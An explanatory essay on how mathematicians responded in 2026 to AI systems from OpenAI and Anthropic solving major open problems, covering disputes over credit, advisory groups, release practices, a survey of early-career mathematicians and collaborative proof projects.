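Most of the evidence so far comes from other technologies or from short experiments in which AI did not change the participants' lives. Mathematicians are a closer case because in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that people had spent whole careers on. One of the companies that developed these systems then asked some of those people for advice.

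### Why mathematicians want more than a correct proof

An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has answered. Some of the most famous are Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven announced in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each. Mathematicians value a solution mainly for what they learn from it, which can be very different from the answer itself.

A simple example is that the first few odd numbers always add up to a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). One proof is a line of algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the pattern never breaks. Another proof uses pebbles arranged in a square, where each odd number is the number of pebbles in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. Both proofs are correct, but the second also shows why the fact is true, and someone who has seen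 it may start to wonder about cubes.

Until recently, nobody could solve a famous problem without finding ideas that other people could reuse. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 prize-winning mathematicians, compares such problems to landmarks and lighthouses, and calls solving them a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes one of his own theorems. As soon as he thought of it, he knew that it was true and that the proof would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding the right concepts to express it.

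Credit is most of what mathematicians earn from a discovery. A theorem brings in no royalties, but being known for it can lead to a job, grants and students. Of the four kinds of stake, credit is the closest thing mathematicians have to a share of the gains. Authors customarily protect it by citing the people whose ideas they used and trying not to rush out a result that a colleague has nearly finished. They also understand their own papers, take responsibility for mistakes and travel to explain the work. A company that does none of this breaks these customs, even if its proof is correct.

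### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians started writing rules for AI well before the worst of the dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, and came out on June 2, 2026. It says mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI, and it makes recommendations to individuals, institutions, governments and industry. According to the London Mathematical Society, its concerns include the reliability of automatically generated results and who gets credit for them.

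The drafting took about eight months. The blog siliconreckoner (2026) describes long discussions among people "whose relations to AI were extremely varied". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the result. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, thought AI offered fantastic possibilities as an honest research assistant. But she told the IMA, in *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, that most of what was going on was "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

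One complaint was secrecy. Jim Portegies, a Dutch mathematician, told Scientific American that after Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a journal. Bachman questioned the Declaration's priorities and argued in *The Leiden Declaration* that its recommendations did more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

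The Declaration gave many mathematicians a say in their profession's position, but no power over the companies. AI results continued to appear over the summer. A disproof of Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points on a plane had appeared in May, and August brought the first explicit example of a kind of algebraic object that had eluded mathematicians for 27 years.

### Navier–Stokes and Tristan Buckmaster's complaint

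The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Millennium problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, so that the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof that such a flow can break down. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

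Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how this happened. On September 1, the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents had a proof after about 88 hours. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

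Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related fluid equations for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They relied heavily on AI from both companies and kept their drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. When they learned that OpenAI was working on a similar problem, they rushed to publish their own results.

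Buckmaster complained that OpenAI might have rushed to pursue an approach it had heard about from their work, and asked whether the drafts in Codex had helped its model. OpenAI said that it had not looked at either man's data while pursuing the proof. It said anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Sam Altman wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. People outside the company cannot easily check whether the data helped.

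OpenAI had also offered Buckmaster a part in the announcement. According to Willison, it was willing to wait until the pair had published, or to let Buckmaster write the paper about OpenAI's proof, but only if Alpöge was not a co-author. Buckmaster declined. By then OpenAI already had the proof, so he could influence only how the news came out and who got credit. Accepting the condition would also have meant taking a share of the credit while denying his colleague one.

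The authorship credit on OpenAI's paper caused further annoyance. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that the only listed author is "OpenAI", which hides who or what contributed the strategy. Buckmaster, by contrast, had credited the basic ideas behind his work to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

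Buckmaster reacted as someone who had used AI all year and got good results from it. Using it had exposed his drafts to the company he came to distrust.

### Two open letters in a week

The day after the announcement, current and former mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) published an *Open Letter about the Mathathon*. Caltech students were organising the Mathathon, a contest planned for October in which teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to supply AI credits worth $2 million. The letter argued that the companies treated mathematics as an advertising opportunity, and that mathematicians then had to check, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or acknowledgement. It accused the companies of research misconduct.

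OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor the next day. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company recognised how disruptive AI's progress was and wanted to engage more with mathematicians, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助* (2026). Nobody had invited the letter's signatories to comment, yet they got a large company to change its plans within about a day. The concession was probably easy, since a student contest mattered much less to OpenAI than its research did.

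The withdrawal also shows how one group's say over AI can reduce another group's use of it. Each team was due to get $20,000 in credits, which few students could afford. The organisers, many of them undergraduates, replied that such events helped young people keep hope and enthusiasm in a confusing time. The Caltech Mathathon's website lists Anthropic but not OpenAI as a supporter, and promises credits worth more than $1 million. Teams would have to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would test whether the teams understood the work. That partly answers the letter's complaint, though mathematicians would still be doing the checking.

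*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* appeared on September 11. All 25 of its first signatories had won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. They argued that companies were harming mathematics by using open problems as a benchmark for their models, because this rewards fast answers over understanding. They also said that hasty announcements left no time to cite earlier work properly. The declaration acknowledges that AI could speed up genuine understanding. It does not ask for a ban or make specific demands of any company, but it says that companies, mathematicians and society must address the problem urgently.

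Unlike the Leiden text, it came from about a week's discussion among the medallists. Tao, who signed it, regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. The haste does not seem to have deterred people, since nearly 8,000 had signed within 11 days.

Tao's change of mind attracted attention. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Tao now wrote that the situation had become much worse. In the same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which they had started planning before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an early signatory of the declaration, told Howlett that the current relationship with AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

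Some mathematicians disagreed with the medallists. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that their objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, so interpreting an AI's proof may also take many mathematicians working together. Nguyen has an obvious interest in the matter, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The medallists might reply that the mathematicians who wrote those long human proofs were among the people who collectively understood them.

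Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, took a position between the two. They opposed blanket bans, which they thought would lead people to hide their use of AI. But they wanted companies to protect unpublished research by default and never to exploit privileged access to it, which would have covered Buckmaster's drafts. They also wanted those most affected to help make the rules.

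### The Advisory Group

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians proposed an independent body instead, and set it up with the company's agreement. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) announced itself on September 21. Its nine members, who include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid. The group publishes its recommendations and offers them to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but it has no power over companies' decisions. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support.

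Its members had taken different positions on the declaration. Hairer was among the first to sign it, while Gowers had published a post explaining why he would not.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) argued that companies had been releasing important results on their own websites with poor scholarship, and that mathematicians could hardly complain if they refused to say how to do better. Hairer also thought it would be hypocritical to back out when a company got in touch, because the declaration had called on companies to act. Finally, Hairer thought that turning OpenAI down would make it easy for the company to portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

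He admitted most of the objections himself. Nine people could not represent a profession with such varied and strongly held views. Companies could ignore the group's advice, and they would certainly try to present that advice in a way that suited them. Any recommendation would upset a sizeable part of the profession.

Jerome Buzzi, who commented on Hairer's post, doubted that advising companies was useful. He wrote that they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested, so mathematicians would do better to organise themselves. The underlying worry is co-optation, in which an organisation brings in its critics to weaken their opposition without giving up any power. AGMAI's independence guards against some of this, because its members can criticise OpenAI in public without losing income. But a company could still cite the group's name while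 taking only the advice it likes.

### What the group asked for

OpenAI had announced, without giving details, that its internal model had produced many significant results, so AGMAI's first task was to advise on results that already existed. The group invited mathematicians to comment and got more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the group's recommendations. People who chose to reply may not be typical, and a plurality can be less than half.

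The document opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, but the rest assumes that they will carry on. The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, because otherwise somebody could spend a year on a problem that a company has already solved in secret.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, that person should release it in the usual way, by posting the paper, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should have its models search for earlier work to cite and rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper. It should also publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. When it releases many results at once, it should also say how it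 chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve. Otherwise, readers see only the successes and may greatly overestimate the model.

The group also wanted companies to pay for people's work to understand the results. It insisted that neither the companies nor AGMAI should decide who gets the money, and proposed leaving this to existing nonprofit organisations. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a Spanish summary of the document, gives grants and conferences as examples of this funding. Mathematicians had just gained a voice, and they used it partly to ask for fair access to the models, a request that both Alonso and the mathematician Matteo Capucci highlight. Capucci (2026) liked the group's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving everyone such access than by solving problems themselves.

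### The 722 manuscripts of October 6

A week later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations. The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Said that it was important to continue |
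| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while looking into alternatives |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| Publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published 10 summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Check proofs formally as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
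| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it had attempted |
| Pay for human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, and pledged $5 million the following week |

The advice seems to have made the release more informative. Because OpenAI published its failures, readers could learn that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly one in eleven. Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that most of the problems got only one prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, says about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The rest relied more on human readers, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release over a sign error. It is impossible to know how much of this OpenAI would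 have done anyway, but it had published little of the kind with earlier results.

OpenAI rejected the first recommendation, however, and said it would keep testing its internal models on mathematics because this would help it build better tools for scientists. AGMAI had formed too late to prevent the work behind these manuscripts. It was early enough to influence what OpenAI did next, but that influence extended only to how the company released results, not to whether it produced them.

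The Association for Human Mathematics responded on October 7 with a statement, AHM (2026), which said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the group's position. It called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post.

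The Association was right about what AGMAI had put first, but calling it the central premise is more debatable. Nearly all of the document is about how to release results, which it says should come out as soon as possible, and OpenAI could fairly claim to have followed some of that advice. The Association's statement also says that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from the group, which is stronger than the company's own wording. Still, OpenAI mentioned the group near the top of its announcement without saying that the group had asked it to stop, which is close to what Hairer had expected.

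Folger's frustration effect could help explain the Association's anger, because OpenAI had heard AGMAI's first request and turned it down. But the Association is a separate organization, whose founders were hostile to the companies before AGMAI existed and might have condemned the release just as strongly if OpenAI had consulted nobody. A better test would be whether AGMAI's members, or the 600 people who had sent in comments, became more or less hostile after October 6.

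Funding followed on October 15. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes a $15 million programme by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a nonprofit that funds science, to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. The programme follows the group's advice more closely than most of the release had, and it addresses the Caltech complaint about unpaid checking. The sum is small for the task, because OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $7,000 for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, even if none of it goes to later results. Euronews' headline *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to the backlash. If so, the protesters outside the group deserve some of the credit.

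Other mathematicians moved towards cooperation. On October 22 and 23, Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) called for lasting partnerships with AI companies, "guided by the mathematics community", and for universities to reward more kinds of work than proving theorems. The call for partnerships was nearly the opposite of the Association's advice to stop working with OpenAI. The participants had accepted an invitation to discuss AI with people from industry, so they were probably more open to such partnerships than the average mathematician.

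### Shepherds on October 26

OpenAI's next large release came on October 26. This time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the results and followed a different plan for each field, an approach it described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). OpenAI released far fewer results than in early October, but some were much more important. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in the same area.

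Specialists are better placed than a general advisory group to say which earlier papers a proof should cite, or which step their colleagues will find hardest. The model found its proof of local smoothing on October 18, and anyone who advised on it before OpenAI published it had at most eight days. The dates also confirm that OpenAI kept testing its internal models on advanced problems after AGMAI asked it to stop.

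Outsiders continued to judge OpenAI's work after the release. In November, a committee of five experts accepted a proof in mathematical physics that OpenAI had published the same day, which gave physicists a clear answer about whether to believe it. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues also reported, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), that the company had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Credit had been the main complaint in September, and two rounds of consultation had not resolved it. Some criticism was broader, such as a November article in the Hindustan Times headlined *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

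### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year came from Anthropic. On November 20, Alpöge, Buckmaster's collaborator, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

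The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Unlike AGMAI's members, they did not need Anthropic to take their advice. Anyone with enough computing power could run the checks, and a failure would have been public and hard to dispute. But the maintainers could judge only whether the proof was correct, and had no say in whether anyone should have attempted the problem with AI, or in when and how the proof came out.

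Their check also did little to help people understand the proof. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. A second version appeared on November 25 with only 76,000 lines. The same reader could finish that one in under a day, though probably without understanding it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran further computer checks and confirmed that version too.

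AGMAI's guidelines treat a proof differently if someone fully understands it and takes responsibility for it. Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the approach to this proof. But he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so at least part of the proof seems to be something nobody yet understands. The guidelines would then call for Anthropic to provide a readable account of the proof and support the people who study it.

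### Why the releases do not show the effect of consultation

The table sets out who had a say in each release, starting with Navier–Stokes, when mathematicians had the least.

| Release | Who had a say before it | Who judged it afterwards | What they seem to have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes, September 8 | Buckmaster, on how to announce a finished proof | Authors and signatories of the open letters | OpenAI dropped a sponsorship and sought advice |
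| 722 manuscripts, October 6 | AGMAI, on how to release finished results | The Association for Human Mathematics, among others | More documentation before the release, and probably the funding after it |
| Results in several fields, October 26 | Expert shepherds, under a different plan for each field | Specialists, including a committee of five | The committee settled whether its field should accept one proof |
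| Riemann hypothesis, November 20 | Alpöge, who guided the proof | The Lean community | They settled whether the proof was correct |

Thousands of people signed a declaration in September, and the later releases in the table prompted no similar declaration. This difference doesn't establish that consultation calmed the dispute, because those who had signed in September had no need to sign again in October. Some may also have become resigned to AI, or been too occupied with reading the new proofs to protest.

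The releases also differed in many other ways. The Navier–Stokes announcement came with an accusation about private data, and the early October release was far larger than the others. The Riemann proof came from a different company and had a human author. Faster checking could also have reduced hostility by sparing mathematicians the unpaid work of finding mistakes. Any of these differences could explain a change in the reaction, whether or not outsiders were given a say.

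OpenAI's plan to consult mathematicians was also a response to their anger, so a simple comparison could make consultation look useless or harmful even if it had prevented something worse. There is no good measure of the backlash either. The statements and open letters came from people who felt strongly enough to write or sign them, and nobody surveyed the same mathematicians about their views of AI companies before and after each release.

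OpenAI could have run a much better test with its 722 manuscripts. Before publication, it could have asked specialists to advise on the citations and presentation for a random half of the problems, and released the manuscripts on the other half unchanged. A survey of specialists on both halves would then have shown whether being consulted made them less hostile or only improved the papers. The survey could not have shown how they would have reacted if OpenAI had accepted the group's first request and stopped.

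## Do mathematicians who work with AI view it more favourably?

The best-known critics of AI companies in September were prize-winning mathematicians with secure careers. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers in short-term posts after a doctorate) have more to lose. Most of them also use AI in their research, so if using AI made people view it more favourably, the effect should appear in their opinions.

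*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports survey answers from 268 early-career mathematicians, collected between September 17 and October 8, 2026. The three researchers, doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first surveyed their own department. For the larger survey, they sent an online form to colleagues at other universities, who shared it through mailing lists and group chats. About 85% of respondents were graduate students. Respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and almost all answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6.

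Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. Those most upset about AI may have been the most likely to reply, especially in the weeks after the Fields medallists' declaration. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal "temperature check" and warn against using it to generalise about what mathematicians believe.

The table gives shares of those who answered each question, as reported by Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. A tenure-track job is one that can become permanent.

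| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you enjoy using AI for research? | No: 55% | Yes: 31% |
| Has AI changed your motivation to do research? | Less motivated: 77% | More motivated: 10% |
| Has your chance of staying in academic maths changed over the last couple of months? | Fallen: 70% | Risen: 9% |
| How will AI affect your chance of a tenure-track job? | Harder to get: 76% | Easier to get: 7% |

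These answers are gloomy even for an unrepresentative group, but people who say they are less likely to stay may still do so. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, while fewer than one in ten had decided to.

### Using AI without enjoying it

The question about enjoyment was for people who use AI in their research, and 230 of the 268 answered it. Most respondents who described their uses did fairly modest things with AI. According to Radar Digital, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove particular results. Only 13% used it to produce complete proofs.

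Of the 181 people who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% used their own money, 23% had help from a department or university, 20% had help from a supervisor or research group, and 12% had free access from an AI company. They could choose more than one answer. About 112 people, or two in five of everyone surveyed, were therefore spending their own money on AI.

Only about 104 people answered the question on enjoyment without saying they disliked using AI, so if all 112 payers answered it, at least eight of them disliked using AI. The true number is probably much higher. It would be about 60 if payers disliked AI as often as other users did.

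Brandenberger and colleagues chose to process the data very little and did not break down opinions by how much people used AI, so the survey can't show whether users viewed AI more favourably than non-users. The selection effect would have complicated such a comparison anyway, since some respondents had refused to use AI because they already objected to it.

The totals show that most users had lost motivation. About 202 people said AI had made them less motivated. Even if all 38 people who skipped the question on enjoyment were non-users who had lost motivation, that would leave about 164 of the 230 users, or about 71%, who had lost it too. Losing motivation isn't the same as opposing AI, but if using AI made people view it more favourably, one would expect fewer users to have lost motivation.

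The written comments help to explain how someone can find AI useful and still be unhappy about it. One respondent was using AI to work on several projects at once and had more time to think about the big picture, but expected AI to overtake them at that too within a year, and wrote that "I am much more pessimistic about the future". Another had no moral objection to trained mathematicians using AI but would have switched the tools off for everyone outside mathematics.

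The first of these comments fits the material-loss theory of resistance. A tool can raise a student's output this year and make it harder for them to get a job in three years, and using it may make the second effect more obvious. A student who has never tried AI can doubt that it is good at mathematics. Some respondents did doubt it, including one who had tested it on a small problem and got a faulty proof.

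Other users were happy. One liked handing an idea to an AI system, seeing where it failed and trying again. Another did not mind machines taking over the search for new results, explaining that "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine". Many of the others were losing the part of mathematics they cared about, but this person was not. Romero reports that 86 respondents would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and six would be very happy.

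Scientists who sign up for AI products are more hopeful, at least about science. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. OpenAI employs or pays Liao, Shan and Chatterji, and the academics had chosen to enrol. The result doesn't conflict with the MIT survey, because people can expect AI to speed up discovery and also to leave them without a job. The pessimistic MIT respondent with several projects, for example, would presumably also have said that AI will speed up discovery.

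### Does use under competitive pressure count as a stake?

Several respondents used AI mainly because other people did. One would have preferred never to use it but feared being left behind. Another had a supervisor who expected heavy use, which left less time to learn things slowly. A student who did not use AI saw AI users publishing more papers and worried that they would look better to employers.

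Suppose two postdocs are competing for one job, and the hiring committee counts papers. Each can write two a year alone or four with AI. If only one uses AI, that person gets the job. If both do, their chances are the same as if neither had, but both have paid for a subscription and may have enjoyed the work less. Each is right to use AI whatever the other does, though both might be glad if it disappeared.

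These postdocs have a stake in AI in that they use it, but they are a poor test of whether use reduces hostility. Use is supposed to reduce hostility because people gain something from the tool, and these postdocs mostly gain protection against rivals who have the same tool. Researchers could distinguish people who enjoy AI from those who are only keeping up by asking whether they would keep it if they could decide for everybody, since those only keeping up would probably say no.

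Control over the tool doesn't solve the problem either. A mathematician can throw away anything a chatbot writes, but cannot control whether competitors use AI. (Control within the task can also slip. One respondent found AI enormously faster at writing code, but it wrote more than they could review, and they found the loss of control depressing.)

The reluctant user who feared being left behind wanted agreed rules for the whole field, and promised to follow them strictly. Such rules would protect that person in a way that free access to AI tools would not. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey, reports OpenAI's November announcement that it would extend free access to as many as 200,000 researchers. That should help students who can't afford the best models. Unequal access to computing power was among the few concerns that respondents shared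 whatever their general opinion of AI. But if everyone had free access, they would all be competing with the same tools and expected to produce more.

Competition has also made people more secretive. One respondent's research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard about the problem and, without warning anyone, sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Other respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work or listing open questions at the end of their papers. They were reacting to what colleagues did with AI, so better behaviour by AI companies would not have been enough to reassure them.

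### The work that would be left

If AI takes over proving theorems, mathematicians could still explain them. Brandenberger and colleagues called this "proof digestion", meaning all the work between checking a proof and the community understanding it deeply, such as giving talks and writing surveys or textbooks. They asked respondents whether they would still want a career in mathematics if this became the main creative task. According to DeepTech, more than half would rather leave.

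DeepTech reports that the most popular reasons for doing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. But many people seem to think they can reach that understanding only by solving problems. One respondent compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it and trust every plank, but you have never touched the rock walls of the valley, and you don't know why the bridge had to be built there.

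Others doubted that anyone would pay for the work. One had trouble imagining that anyone would fund proof digestion on a large scale, and thought that people with permanent jobs were leading the discussion of it. DeepTech quotes a commenter on Terence Tao's blog with a similar concern, who reckoned that the $15 million programme for evaluating AI's results would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

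Senior mathematicians requested something different from what younger ones wanted. The Advisory Group had asked companies to pay for people to understand AI's results, and the companies agreed to fund some of that work. Many early-career mathematicians might accept such money for part of their time, but most do not want explaining machines' proofs to be their main job, and none of the Advisory Group's recommendations could offer them the work they had trained for.

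Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which being first to publish matters most, and to reward understanding and judgement instead. Departments would hire partly on the basis of talks, discussions and oral examinations. This would help with one respondent's worry about how a hiring committee could tell that a candidate is clever if AI can reproduce all of the candidate's papers. It would also weaken the race to publish, but it would not bring back the pleasure of solving a problem first, and universities would have to change quickly to help people already looking for jobs. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents thought their departments were not doing enough about AI.

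### From astonishment to grief

Mathematicians' mood was already poor before the October 6 release. The day before, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described their response to AI as grief, anger and "a desperate search for fresh ideas". After the release, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began gathering short responses to it in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Contributors left out their employers and career stages to show that they were all in the same position, but this makes it harder to compare people who have secure jobs with people who don't.

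Some contributors were amazed. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned that OpenAI's model had solved two seemingly unrelated problems using a favourite trick of his, from two papers he knew well. He concluded that mathematicians should take a much broader view of what they do instead of retreating to whatever still seems human.

Xiaolei Wu found that the list contained almost all the major open problems in his field. He had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, and guessed that he had failed because he lacked the newest model or enough computing time. Using AI had led him to expect something like this, but about a year later.

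Nicholas Williams thought people would still have to find good questions and understand the answers, but felt sad that solving problems no longer set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford reported "disorientation and bewilderment" and worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

The angriest of these responses came from Henry Wilton, who accused OpenAI of using up a stock of open problems that belonged to everyone. He argued that mathematicians had built up this stock over decades or centuries, and used the problems to set goals and measure progress. "The value they have is the value we have given them", he wrote. He added that the company's models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available for free.

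Anyone can read the solutions, and a solved problem often leads to new ones, which answers part of this complaint. But a problem can be solved for the first time only once, and a student who had hoped to build a career on doing so has lost that chance, much as English labourers lost the use of common land when landlords enclosed it. The complaint is also about how the gains were divided. Mathematicians supplied the problems and much of the training material, while OpenAI got the publicity and a better model. Wilton also said that OpenAI had not shared how often its model failed, although the company had published some statistics on its attempts.

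### Asking mathematicians directly

Two later projects could show more about which mathematicians hold which views. In October, Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol invited mathematicians to answer either six or fourteen open questions in his *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026). Some questions ask about respondents' place in the profession and the economy, because he wanted to know how their views depended on it. He checks respondents' identities and posts their answers in full, with or without their names.

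This is close to asking what stake each person has. But the answers are short essays by volunteers. They can reveal reasons that a multiple-choice form would miss, but cannot show how common those reasons are. One reader asked for an anonymous survey with charts by career stage, job security and home ownership. Hagen replied that he understood others were planning something similar with social scientists.

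A website that opened in November lets mathematicians vote on statements about AI in mathematics. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, described how it works. Mathematicians who have published a journal article in the past five years prove who they are through ORCID, a register of researchers, and receive an anonymous link. They then rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and can add their own. After rating a statement, they can see how everyone else voted if at least five people have answered.

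The identity check excludes people with no connection to mathematics, which the MIT survey could not guarantee. It also excludes many students who have not yet published, who are among those with the most at stake. Seeing the results might influence how people rate the next statement.

### Terence Tao's case for letting more people in

Tao has argued that computers could let far more people take part in research. Most mathematical papers have only a few authors, partly because a single mistake can ruin a proof, so each author has to check the others' work or know them well enough to trust it. With a language such as Lean, an organiser can divide a big proof into hundreds of small steps and accept a step from a stranger, since the computer will reject it if it is wrong.

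Amateurs would still have to write their steps in Lean, which takes a long time to learn, but AI could translate ordinary mathematical writing into code and fill in the routine parts. Mathematics might then resemble astronomy, where amateurs find comets and help classify galaxies.

Tao tried this out in the Equational Theories Project, which he launched in September 2024. It concerned laws that an operation on two objects may obey. For example, averaging two numbers gives the same answer in either order, but when you average repeatedly, the result depends on how you group the numbers. Averaging 0 and 4 gives 2, and averaging that with 8 gives 5. If you start with 4 and 8 instead, you get 6, and averaging 0 with that gives 3. So the law that order doesn't matter does not imply the law that grouping doesn't matter.

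The project set out to determine whether each of 4,694 such laws implied each of the others, which made just over 22 million questions. Volunteers could settle one question by hand, or write a program that settled a million, without following what everyone else was doing. They finished in 2025, and the paper has more than 30 authors. They relied mainly on conventional theorem-proving software, and chatbots played only a small part.

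Other projects show that the idea has promise but also faces a threat. DeepTech reports on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about three-dimensional spaces that a mathematician had already proved on paper.

| Project | People | What the computers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a new proof about sums of sets into Lean, 2023 | More than 20 | Checked each step |
| Finding the fifth "busy beaver" number, 2022–24 | More than 20, many of them amateurs | Sorted through millions of cases and checked the proof |
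| Equational Theories Project, 2024–25 | More than 30 named authors | Settled most questions and checked all the answers |
| Putting the proof of the Poincaré conjecture into Lean, 2026 | 4 | AI helped to write millions of lines of code |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 1 mathematician at Anthropic, by the company's account | AI found much of the proof and a checker verified it |

The busy beaver project is probably the best example of what Tao had in mind. It showed that, among very simple programs of a certain kind that eventually stop, the longest-running one takes 47,176,870 steps. A contributor known only by the username mxdys completed the computer-checked proof, which others could accept without knowing this person's name or qualifications.

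Amateurs have also used chatbots to solve mathematical problems. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, an amateur, used AI to settle one of the many questions left by Paul Erdős. Tao warned at the time that AI was mostly solving the easier Erdős problems, which few experts had seriously tried.

### Whether the case has held up

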